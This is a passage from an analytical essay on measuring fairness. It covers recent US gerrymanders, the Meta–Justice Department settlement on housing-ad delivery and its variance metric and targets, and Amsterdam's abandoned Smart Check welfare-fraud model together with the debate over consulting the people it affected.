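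California's voters had done the opposite a year earlier, when 64 per cent approved a map designed to take five seats from Republicans. Its supporters presented it as an answer to Texas. A simulation of California could show how far the map departs from a neutral one, but not whether that departure made the whole House fairer. Maryland's senate president made the same argument in 2011, telling Democrats they had an obligation to respond to Republican gains in other states. The disagreement is about whether to judge fairness within a state or across the country. Anyone who uses the efficiency gap or Kagan's baseline is assuming that the state is the right unit.

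The midterms also tested how predictable gerrymanders are. Roberts had doubted that judges could forecast how a map would perform, while Kagan thought modern data had made gerrymanders reliable against all but "titanic shifts" in opinion. The Democrats' share of the national vote rose by about nine points, and Republicans did not win most of the seats they had hoped to gain. In Texas, Republicans went from 25 seats to 24. Political analysts called the result a *dummymander*, a gerrymander that backfires because it spreads the favoured party's voters too thinly, as happens to A in the five-district state when six voters per district change sides.

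Yet Texas Republicans won 24 of the 38 seats with about 47 per cent of the two-party vote. By the short formula, the efficiency gap was about 19 per cent in their favour, or seven seats. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the mapmakers' choices from the effect of where Texans live. To do that, researchers would have to apply the 2026 votes to simulated maps, as *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025) did for earlier elections, using 5,000 maps for each state and redistricting cycle.

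## The Meta housing advertisements settlement: a measure agreed between opponents

In the gerrymandering cases, judges had to decide whether the law gave them any basis for choosing a measure. In 2022 the US government and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, avoided putting that question to a judge by agreeing on a measure themselves. They set a formula for the gap between the people who could have seen a housing advertisement and the people who did, and Meta promised to keep that gap small. They did this while disagreeing about whether Meta had broken the law, and even about whether the law applied to it.

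The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. In 2019, the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Meta with violating it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022) lists three allegations. Meta had let advertisers include or exclude people using categories based on protected characteristics. It had offered a tool that used the same characteristics, in part, to find users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Its software had also used these characteristics to predict who would respond to an ad, and chosen whom to show it to accordingly.

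The third problem was the hardest to fix because Meta could withdraw a targeting option or a tool, but it still had to choose which eligible users would see each ad. After three years of negotiation, the government filed its lawsuit and the settlement on the same day in June 2022. Meta paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, stopped using the similarity tool for housing ads, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System.

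### From the eligible audience to the actual audience

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta defines the *eligible audience* as all users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* consists of the eligible users who saw the housing ad. An *impression* is one display of an ad, so a person who sees the same ad five times accounts for five impressions.

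Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system compares the two audiences:

1. It adds up all the ads that eligible users saw in the past 30 days and works out each group's share of those impressions. This is the *eligible ratio*.
2. Once the housing ad is running, it works out each group's share of that ad's impressions. This is the *delivery ratio*.
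3. It calculates the distance between the two, which the parties call the *variance*.
4. It changes the advertiser's bids to reduce the distance, and then measures again.

The formula for the distance is

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

This is a simple case of the Earth Mover's Distance. It gives the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two ratios to match.

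Suppose a landlord advertises a flat, and 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible to see the ad. In the past month each woman saw 300 ads and each man saw 200, so women account for 300,000 of the 500,000 impressions and the eligible ratio is 60 to 40. Meta then shows the landlord's ad 2,000 times, 1,440 times to women and 560 times to men, which is a delivery ratio of 72 to 28.

variance = ½ × (|0.60 − 0.72| + |0.40 − 0.28|) = 0.12

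The variance is 12 per cent, and removing it would require shifting 240 impressions from women to men. If the parties had chosen to count each eligible user once, the baseline would have been 50 to 50 and the variance 22 per cent.

To change who sees the ad, the system intervenes in the auction that Meta runs whenever it has space to fill. Each competing ad gets a score:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality of the ad

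Say a man opens Facebook, and a landlord's ad has a bid of 10, a 3 per cent chance of a response and a quality score of 0.10. Its total value is 0.40, and it loses to an ad with a value of 0.44. If the system multiplies the landlord's bid by 1.2, the value rises to 0.46 and the man sees the landlord's ad. The system can also lower bids for users in a group that has seen the ad too often.

The part of the system that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not anyone's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to help. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the result is the same as if it had used those characteristics directly. The objection that employers adjust their hiring by race to pass the four-fifths rule therefore applies to this remedy too.

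### Estimating race

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has no record of their race. It estimates race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live. Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a particular area. For someone with that surname in that area, the estimated chance of being Black is

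(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67 per cent

Meta assigns people to a group if the estimate passes 50 per cent, so it would count this person as Black. It would be wrong about one in three such people.

Errors like these can make delivery look more even than it is. If the estimates were no better than random guesses, the eligible and actual audiences would appear to have almost the same racial make-up, however skewed the delivery was. The consulting firm that reviewed Meta's figures found that the results were sensitive to the 50 per cent threshold, but accepted it because researchers and regulators commonly use it.

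To protect privacy, Meta measures race only for groups of users and adds random noise to the totals, a technique called *differential privacy*. This makes it hard to work out an individual's estimated race from the published totals. It also makes Meta harder to check, because the company could attribute an outsider's conflicting result to the noise. Imana and colleagues complain that Meta's public documents don't state how much noise it adds.

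### The targets and the reviewer

By June 2022 the parties had agreed on what to measure but not on how small the variance had to be. If they couldn't settle that by December, the agreement would lapse and the lawsuit would resume. They needed a short extension, and in January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that the parties had agreed on targets for *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results the reviewer later reported.

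| Characteristic and limit | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | From December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets were slightly lower when the parties also counted ads with as few as 300 impressions. The landlord's ad, with a variance of 12 per cent, would be among the 8.3 per cent of ads allowed to exceed the wider limit for sex.

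Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the government approved the choice. Every four months Meta reported its coverage and Guidehouse recalculated it. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the two sets of figures matched to the decimal place in every category. Meta had met some earlier targets only narrowly. For the last four months of 2023, Guidehouse reported that 81.3 per cent of ads with at least 300 impressions were within the 10 per cent limit for race, against a target of 80.1 per cent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, a case page last updated in January 2025, lists five such reports.

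Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. It also ran invented users through Meta's process to check the sampling and the arithmetic, but it didn't place its own ads to see who received them. The agreement let it ask for more information and take a refusal to court. Even so, its reports mainly show that Meta applied the formula correctly to its own data.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues ran two copies of each ad for a day each, with a budget of $20 per copy, and labelled one copy as a housing ad to switch the system on. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers used ads for other things, including golf, a hair product and university courses. They did this 36 times, half to study race and half to study sex, with audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records.

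The system succeeded on the agreed measure. In all 18 comparisons, the variance for race was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. In 15 of them, the system brought the variance below 5 per cent. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratio by averaging the results of the ads run with the system on. This is slightly circular, because those ads will tend to be close to their own average. But the make-up of the accounts that Meta had matched to the voter lists was almost the same as the estimate, which makes the finding more credible.

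Switching the system on also reduced the number of people who saw the same ads by about 10 per cent on average, and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less. Philosophers and lawyers call this *levelling down*, where the gap shrinks because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Meta could narrow gaps this way and still meet every target.

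The gap can be reduced without this. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. But to do this for its advertisers, Meta would have to use estimated race openly, which its own system avoids.

Meta had meanwhile extended the system beyond the settlement. Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that it covered American employment and credit ads from October 2023 and would later cover housing and employment ads in Canada. According to Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* (2025), a wider category of financial products and services replaced credit in January 2025. None of these extensions had targets agreed with the government. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43 to 44 per cent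 of its impressions went to Black users, close to the estimated baseline of 42 per cent. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, not much below the 60 to 65 per cent they saw with no label. They tested only one ad, but the results suggest that the negotiated targets had made a real difference to housing ads.

### What the parties agreed on

Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that the company "cannot wait for consensus" on algorithmic fairness before acting. The settlement shows how much opponents can do without that consensus. The two sides agreed on whom to count, how to calculate the distance, which limits to apply and who would check the results. As in hiring law, they agreed without sharing reasons, but they left even more open. Meta denied all wrongdoing. The agreement describes the variances as ones "which the United States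 alleges" that Meta's system introduced, so Meta promised to reduce them without admitting that it had caused them. The agreement also does not explain why a skewed audience is discriminatory.

The targets got their authority from the parties' consent and a court order. In approving a settlement, a judge checks that its terms are lawful and clear, that it resolves the claims in the lawsuit, and that there was no collusion. The judge found this settlement "fair, reasonable, and in the public interest", but that finding did not cover whether a variance of 10 per cent is fair to people looking for homes. In their joint memorandum, the parties told the court that it did not have to decide the merits of the case.

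When Guidehouse verified that Meta had met the targets, it established that Meta had complied with the agreement. Whether the measure captures discrimination in the delivery of housing ads is a separate question, which rechecking the calculations could not answer. Public statements sometimes blurred the distinction between compliance and the absence of discrimination. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Kristen Clarke, who led the department's civil rights division, promised to ensure that the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery". But Meta could meet the targets in full while 19 per cent of the larger ads exceeded the wider limit for race.

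The measure's validity depends on what people think it should capture. Comparing the eligible and actual audiences makes good sense if the wrong is that Meta's software adds a skew the advertiser didn't ask for, because the comparison isolates Meta's contribution. The government's third allegation was close to this. The measure is much weaker if the wrong is that some groups have less chance to find out about homes. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero, because men and women each account for 100 views.

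### A baseline that may already be skewed

The agreed measure compares delivery with the eligible audience, so any skew in that audience carries over into the result, as the independent test happened to show. The researchers uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts, so the eligible audience was about 43 per cent Black. The system then adjusted delivery towards that figure. By the agreed measure there was almost nothing to correct, although Black voters on the lists were less likely than white voters to see the ads.

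The weighting by past impressions has a similar effect. Meta can defend it by pointing out that it can only show ads to people who are online, and some people are online more than others. But if its software has already been showing one group fewer ads, that group has a lower baseline. And if a landlord aims an ad at an area where most users are white, the system will try to deliver it to a mostly white audience. The simulated electoral maps could inherit bias from a legislature's criteria in the same way.

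### Where the thresholds came from

The parties published no argument for 10 per cent, or for 81 per cent of ads, and bargaining probably explains both figures better than any principle does. The government could threaten a trial, and Meta could threaten to argue that the Fair Housing Act didn't apply to it. Only Meta could test what the system was able to do, an advantage few defendants have. The agreement required Meta to report its tests at monthly meetings and work towards proposing targets. The stricter target for race, once smaller ads were included, was 56.8 per cent, which looks more like the outcome of such tests than anyone's view of what home-seekers deserve.

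The targets for race were also looser than those for sex. The reason was probably technical, since Meta had to estimate race and divide users into four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other) instead of two. It is hard to think of a theory of discrimination that would justify more inequality by race than by sex.

With four groups, the formula can also hide a large loss to a small group. Suppose Black users make up 12 per cent of an ad's baseline but get only 3 per cent of its impressions, and each of the other three groups gains three percentage points. The variance is ½ × (9 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 9 per cent, so the ad is within the wider limit, even though Black users saw it a quarter as often as the baseline implies. A gap that large would have been obvious under the four-fifths rule, which uses ratios. An agency might also have asked the employer to justify it, whereas Meta didn't have to explain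 any individual ad as long as enough others met the limits.

Meta could also choose which ads would not meet the limit. Coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that if the largest 19 per cent of ads were the ones left out, the limit would not apply to 79 per cent of all impressions. They don't claim that Meta did this, but the targets wouldn't have prevented it. They recommend separate targets for small and large advertisers.

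A negotiated threshold can be arbitrary without doing harm. The four-fifths figure was also a compromise, and a loose target that Meta would meet may have helped more people than a strict one it would have fought in court for years. That gave the government a reason to sign, but it doesn't show that an ad with a variance of 9 per cent treats people fairly.

### People outside the talks

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper by Meta's engineers, says the system drew on several years of consultation with advocates, researchers and policymakers. The targets did not need approval from any of these people, from users who might miss an ad for a home, or from landlords who might pay more to place one. Only Meta and the government, acting together, could ask the court to change the terms. The government represented the public,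 and enforcing civil rights law is part of its job, but it had to make concessions to get a settlement, and the people who were harmed by them had no vote.

The lawsuit alleged discrimination on all seven grounds in the Fair Housing Act, but the settlement's targets covered only sex and race. They did not protect families with children if Meta's software mostly showed a flat to childless people. The system also measured sex and race separately. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is a quarter each Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and Meta shows it only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. The variance is zero for both sex and race, even though no Black women or white men saw the ad.

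In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, published by the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) proposes different minimum standards. She would count people instead of impressions, forbid levelling down, cover every protected characteristic, and include ads for education, insurance and health care. The goals would not depend on Meta's past ad delivery, and outsiders could audit the results in full. Meta's system met its targets but falls short of these standards. Her list is also a stated theory of fairness, and Meta never agreed to it. She can fairly claim to pay more attention to home-seekers, but to show that they would choose her standards, someone would have to ask them, as Amsterdam did when it consulted residents about a model for detecting welfare fraud.

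### After June 2026

The agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and there seems to have been no public announcement of an extension or a replacement. Meta kept the advertising categories that the system had relied on. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of web page changes, recorded only trivial edits to Meta's page about them that summer, and the page still covered housing, employment and financial ads in September. The page doesn't show whether the system was still adjusting bids, or how well. Once the term ended, Meta no longer had to meet the targets or report to a reviewer.

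The government had also promised not to sue Meta over the same matters during the settlement's term. That promise ended too, and the permanent release covers only claims that existed in 2022, so the government could in principle sue over later ads. That seems unlikely, because the Justice Department had spent the previous year dismantling disparate-impact rules.

The formula is as easy to calculate as before, but it no longer has the parties' consent. A state or civil rights group that wanted to hold Meta to it would have to persuade a court that the formula measures discrimination in housing ads, which neither party had to do in 2022.

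## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: consulting the people affected

Meta and the US government could agree on a measure without the approval of the people who might miss housing advertisements. Amsterdam consulted more widely when it built Smart Check, a computer model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. From 2021 the city explained its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council told the city to abandon the project. The city changed the model to meet some of the objections, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and then abandoned it.

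Over six years, the Dutch national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. It had used an algorithm to look for likely cases. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that it could do better, and it was unusually open. The city gave its model to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports on request and later ran the reporters' tests on its own data. Lighthouse published the results in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

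### What the model predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and passes it to investigators if it looks doubtful. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

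The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city estimated that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

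Smart Check gave each application a score based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Smart Check labelled applications scoring above 0.56 "investigation-worthy". According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check the label, a second would investigate if necessary, and a third would decide on the benefit.

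The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so if they had misjudged one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same. And "investigation-worthy" is vaguer than "fraudulent". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

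### Four totals to divide by

The city counted an applicant as wrongly flagged if the model labelled the application as worth investigating but it turned out not to need investigation. Lighthouse Reports uses the results of the city's original model to compare four definitions of fairness.

| What has to be equal | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
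| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (*false discovery rate*) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (*false positive share*) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (*false positive rate*) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the false discovery rate, which is used to assess predictive parity. COMPAS produced the same kind of conflict in Florida.

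Amsterdam chose the false positive share because a needless investigation is a burden, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the efficiency of the predictions and too little to their effect on vulnerable people.

The City of Amsterdam's general guidance, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), takes a similar approach. It contains a decision tree, developed by a project called Aequitas, that leads designers to a measure through a series of questions. If a system can hurt the people it selects, the tree directs designers to false positives. They then have to decide whom they are most concerned about, a value judgment that the tree makes explicit but leaves to them. The false discovery rate is for designers most concerned about people who get the intervention, the false positive rate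 for those most concerned about people who don't deserve it, and the false positive share for those most concerned about everyone in the group.

The choice between the last two rows of the table matters because a model can treat the two groups equally on one measure and unequally on the other. The two rows together show what share of each group needed no investigation, which was 13.7 / 25.9, or about 53 per cent, for Dutch applicants and 17.7 / 43.9, or about 40 per cent, for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to 13.7 per cent, the model would have been fair by the city's own definition. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have faced a 13.7 / 40.3 = 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one.

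The false positive share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate. The city only needs to know how many people applied and how many it wrongly flagged, while the rate also requires knowing how many of the people it didn't flag had done nothing wrong. But honest applicants have the strongest complaint about a needless investigation, and the share, which the city uses, allows honest people in one group to be wrongly flagged at a higher rate if others in that group make more mistakes.

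Another question in the handbook's tree is whether designers trust their labels. If they don't, the handbook recommends a different approach. Smart Check's designers probably shouldn't have trusted theirs, or at least not entirely, because all the figures in the table except those in the first row depend on someone's judgment about which applications deserved investigation.

### Changing the weight of past cases

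The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

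The designers responded by *reweighting* the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the records cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applications deserved investigation. A designer could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, so that each group contributes 50. Among the sound applications, each of the 60 Western ones would count as about 0.83 and each of the 40 non-Western ones as 1.25. A model trained on the weighted records would learn no overall link between a Western nationality and a sound application.

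Amsterdam's weights fit the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal". Someone who trusted the records would say the designers had distorted them.

Reweighting worked by the city's measure, since the model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting also substantially widened that gap, which the city had not examined. The designers had adjusted only for nationality, so men also remained at a disadvantage.

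Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that this approach had no natural end. A model that treats migrants fairly overall may still treat migrant women unfairly, and fixing that may still leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each narrower group also contains fewer people, which makes bias harder to detect.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The direction of the bias reversed, as the table shows.

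| More likely to be wrongly flagged | By caseworkers | By the original model | After reweighting | In the live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parenthood | Not tested by the city | Full-time parents | Full-time parents, by more | People with children |

Nobody has explained the reversal. It is easier to see why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but caseworkers normally flagged only around 7 per cent of people. Suppose that half the training cases and 7 per cent of ordinary applications deserve investigation, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. An application with a score of 0.56 then has odds of 0.56 / 0.44 in the training data, but only

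(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

among ordinary applications, which is a chance of about 9 per cent. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed this part of the problem by raising the cutoff.

The city's account of the pilot is more favorable than the reporters'. According to Open Research Amsterdam, a website where the city publishes research, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the test for bias was inconclusive. The reporters found that investigations had increased and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right cases. The reporters' account is better supported because they published their figures, although the city did the calculations for them and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

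Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. The women's rate would be 22 per cent higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 per cent, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about one time in 30. A gap can therefore look large and still leave some doubt about whether the model caused it.

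Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination, and the elected city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

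The city then went back to its caseworkers, who had biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept, since many of the objections to Smart Check apply to people too. Under the comparative approach that Amartya Sen recommends, the city would ask whether the model or the caseworkers were less unfair. It couldn't tell from the pilot, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

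### What the Participation Council objected to

City staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, explaining its purpose, the data it used and how they had analysed it for bias. After two more meetings, the council's members wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The city's analysts did not find the bias against migrants until May, so the letter can't have been a reaction to the test results.

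Open Research Amsterdam lists three objections. Members thought it discriminatory to treat someone's age as a sign of possible fraud. They thought the city was using far too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. They also objected to officials running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city acted on the first objection without giving up the project. It removed age and reduced the number of characteristics. Consultation helped here because recipients objected to something the designers had been willing to include.

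The second objection in the letter, which was harder to accommodate, was that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. None of the four fairness measures can capture this objection, because they all compare groups. By the city's definition, a model that needlessly flags 15 per cent of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is as fair as one that needlessly flags 1 per cent of both. If fairness includes not bothering people without good reason, the Participation Council had identified something the city's measure left out, and the measure lacked content validity. The city did care about the total number of investigations, but it treated that as a matter of effectiveness.

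The third objection was about who had the right to decide. The elected city council might have provided some democratic control, but its members learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said members were "being informed" and not asked to vote.

All this reflected a general distrust of the project. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said everyone was against it. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the suspicion recipients felt from officials. She had always said the existing process was discriminatory, so its bias did not persuade her that the city needed a model. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare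 and hadn't applied.

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members had strong feelings about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but members who would have rejected any version of the model were addressing whether the city should have one, while the city was mainly asking them how to build it.

Their attitude may be fairly common. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research into what benefit recipients think about AI in welfare decisions. The prospect of a right to appeal raised their trust only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of such systems.

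### The case for defining measures together

People other than officials could help choose the city's definition of fairness. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian argue that researchers should often define *thick concepts*, which both describe and evaluate, together with the people those concepts affect. Their main example is well-being, but fairness is thick too, since someone who calls an investigation unfair is both describing what happened and objecting to it.

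They see three ways to handle a thick concept. Researchers can turn it into a technical term, so that "well-being" means a score on a life-satisfaction scale and carries no claim about what is good for anyone. They can make the value judgment themselves and argue for it. Or they can make that judgment through a legitimate political process that takes account of the people whose lives the research may change.

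Alexandrova and Fabian accept that a technical term may be enough for highly theoretical work, and that researchers may rely on their own judgment when a result holds on any definition. They reject both approaches when the research is close to policy. People still read the ordinary meaning into a technical term, and researchers have a duty to foresee this misuse. Researchers also have a duty to study things that matter to the communities supporting them, and they neglect it if they define the concept so that it no longer involves a value.

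The objection to researchers judging for themselves is that they may impose their values on other people. Some economists in Britain found that mental illness was the strongest influence on life satisfaction, and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy. A government that followed this advice might make therapy a condition of unemployment benefits, and claimants would then have to live with a definition of well-being that nobody had asked them about. Even a definition with a distinguished history in philosophy can lack legitimacy if nobody consulted the people it affects.

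Amsterdam's choice of the false positive share fits the second description. Officials thought about the harm of investigations and gave an ethical reason for their measure, which is more than many organisations do. But the city's account of its meetings with the Participation Council mentions no discussion of which definition to use.

Alexandrova and Fabian propose *coproduction*, in which researchers, service providers and members of the public share power over a measure. Recipients know what it is like to live with the problem, researchers know the theories and the statistics, and service providers know what will work in an office. All three should help define the concept, decide how to represent it with numbers, and set the procedures for collecting those numbers.

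They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in sudden financial difficulty. The charity wanted to know whether its work helped them to "thrive". A survey of its users, which drew 1,550 responses, asked among other things what other people get wrong about thriving in their circumstances. A working group then brought together equal numbers of people who had experienced financial insecurity, Turn2us staff and academics. Members interviewed people from groups other than their own, 23 times in all, and the academics picked out the common themes. The working group debated these themes until it agreed on a theory of thriving. Twelve more people with experience of hardship then reviewed the theory, mostly asking for changes to the wording, and the charity put the result to its users in a second survey.

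To promote equality, the organisers paid participants the equivalent of the London living wage, drew up rules to stop anyone dominating the discussion, and planned to credit them as co-authors. The Participation Council had a much weaker position. It could comment on a model the city had already designed, and the city was free to ignore its conclusion.

Turn2us and its partners produced a concept and some possible questions, but no validated scale. They had decided that the charity's various activities needed different measures. Standard measures suited none of these activities well, because some questionnaires were too long for a person desperate for money and others barely registered the help Turn2us gave. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that coproduction may lead to a compromised measure or none at all.

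### The case for keeping stakeholders out

*We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, an article in *Philosophy of Science*, takes the opposite view. People who favour coproduction assume that there are many routes to a successful measurement, so researchers can choose one that suits stakeholders' values. The article objects that nobody has shown this, and offers seismology as evidence against it. Seismologists managed to quantify the size of earthquakes by excluding stakeholders' values from the design and testing of their measures.

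Choosing a measure without consulting the people affected might make its results easier to check. Older scales graded an earthquake by what people felt and what damage it did, so the grade depended partly on where people lived and how they had built their houses. Seismologists calculate an earthquake's magnitude from the ground movement that instruments record, and observers in different places can check one another's results. Such checking would have been much harder if residents had been able to insist that the scale reflect their own losses.

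The Turn2us project is good evidence that people with very different backgrounds can agree on what a concept means. It doesn't answer the objection, because the article is about whether they can then turn that concept into a successful quantity, and Turn2us had not reached that stage.

For Smart Check, the objection applies most strongly to the counting. Someone has to decide whether each flagged application needed investigating. The figures would be worthless if either officials who wanted the model to succeed or recipients' advocates could reclassify doubtful cases after seeing the totals. The people who count should follow a rule set beforehand and, ideally, should not know which result anyone hopes for.

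But the comparison with earthquakes fails for the choice between the four measures. All four could pass a consistency test like the one Regnault used on thermometers, so the city can't use more testing to decide whether to divide by all applicants or only by the honest ones. That choice depends on values, and if stakeholders have no say, officials will make it based on their own.

It would be sensible for the people affected to help choose the definition of fairness, and for everyone with an interest in the result to stay out of the counting. Alexandrova and Fabian would probably find this division too neat, because they think technical decisions often involve hidden value judgments. In their example, patients consider an ability crucial to their quality of life, but specialists drop the question about it because its statistics are poor. Smart Check's labels involved a similar decision. A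 recipient and an investigator may disagree about whether a forgotten form makes an application "investigation-worthy", so recipients should also have a say in that rule, but only before the counting starts.

### Advice without a veto

If the Participation Council had endorsed the false positive share, the city would have had a good answer to anyone who accused it of imposing a definition on welfare recipients, but the endorsement would not have proved the definition right. An honest non-Dutch applicant with a 34 per cent chance of being needlessly flagged could still complain that the chance for an honest Dutch applicant was 26 per cent. The approval of 15 other people would not answer that complaint, because they spoke for about 35,000 people who are affected in different ways, and a majority can easily overlook a minority's complaint.

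An endorsement would not have amounted to consent to the system either. People can help choose the least bad way of distributing investigations while believing that the city should not use a model to decide whom to investigate. This is a larger problem for Amsterdam than it was for Turn2us, whose users mostly wanted the charity's help. In the Meta settlement, both sides could have refused to settle and gone to trial, so each side's signature was evidence that it consented. The Participation Council could only withdraw from the discussions, and the pilot went ahead without it.

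This doesn't mean recipients should have had a veto. Other residents pay for welfare, so they have an interest in how the city spends the money, and some applicants might have welcomed a model that spared them an unnecessary home visit. An elected council could reasonably settle such conflicts, but it would have needed to discuss the project before officials had spent years on it, and to be told that the people consulted had asked the city to stop.

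The city still presents the episode as a success for participation. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* says the Participation Council "provided valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use but omits the rejection, which the city reports on a separate page about the project.

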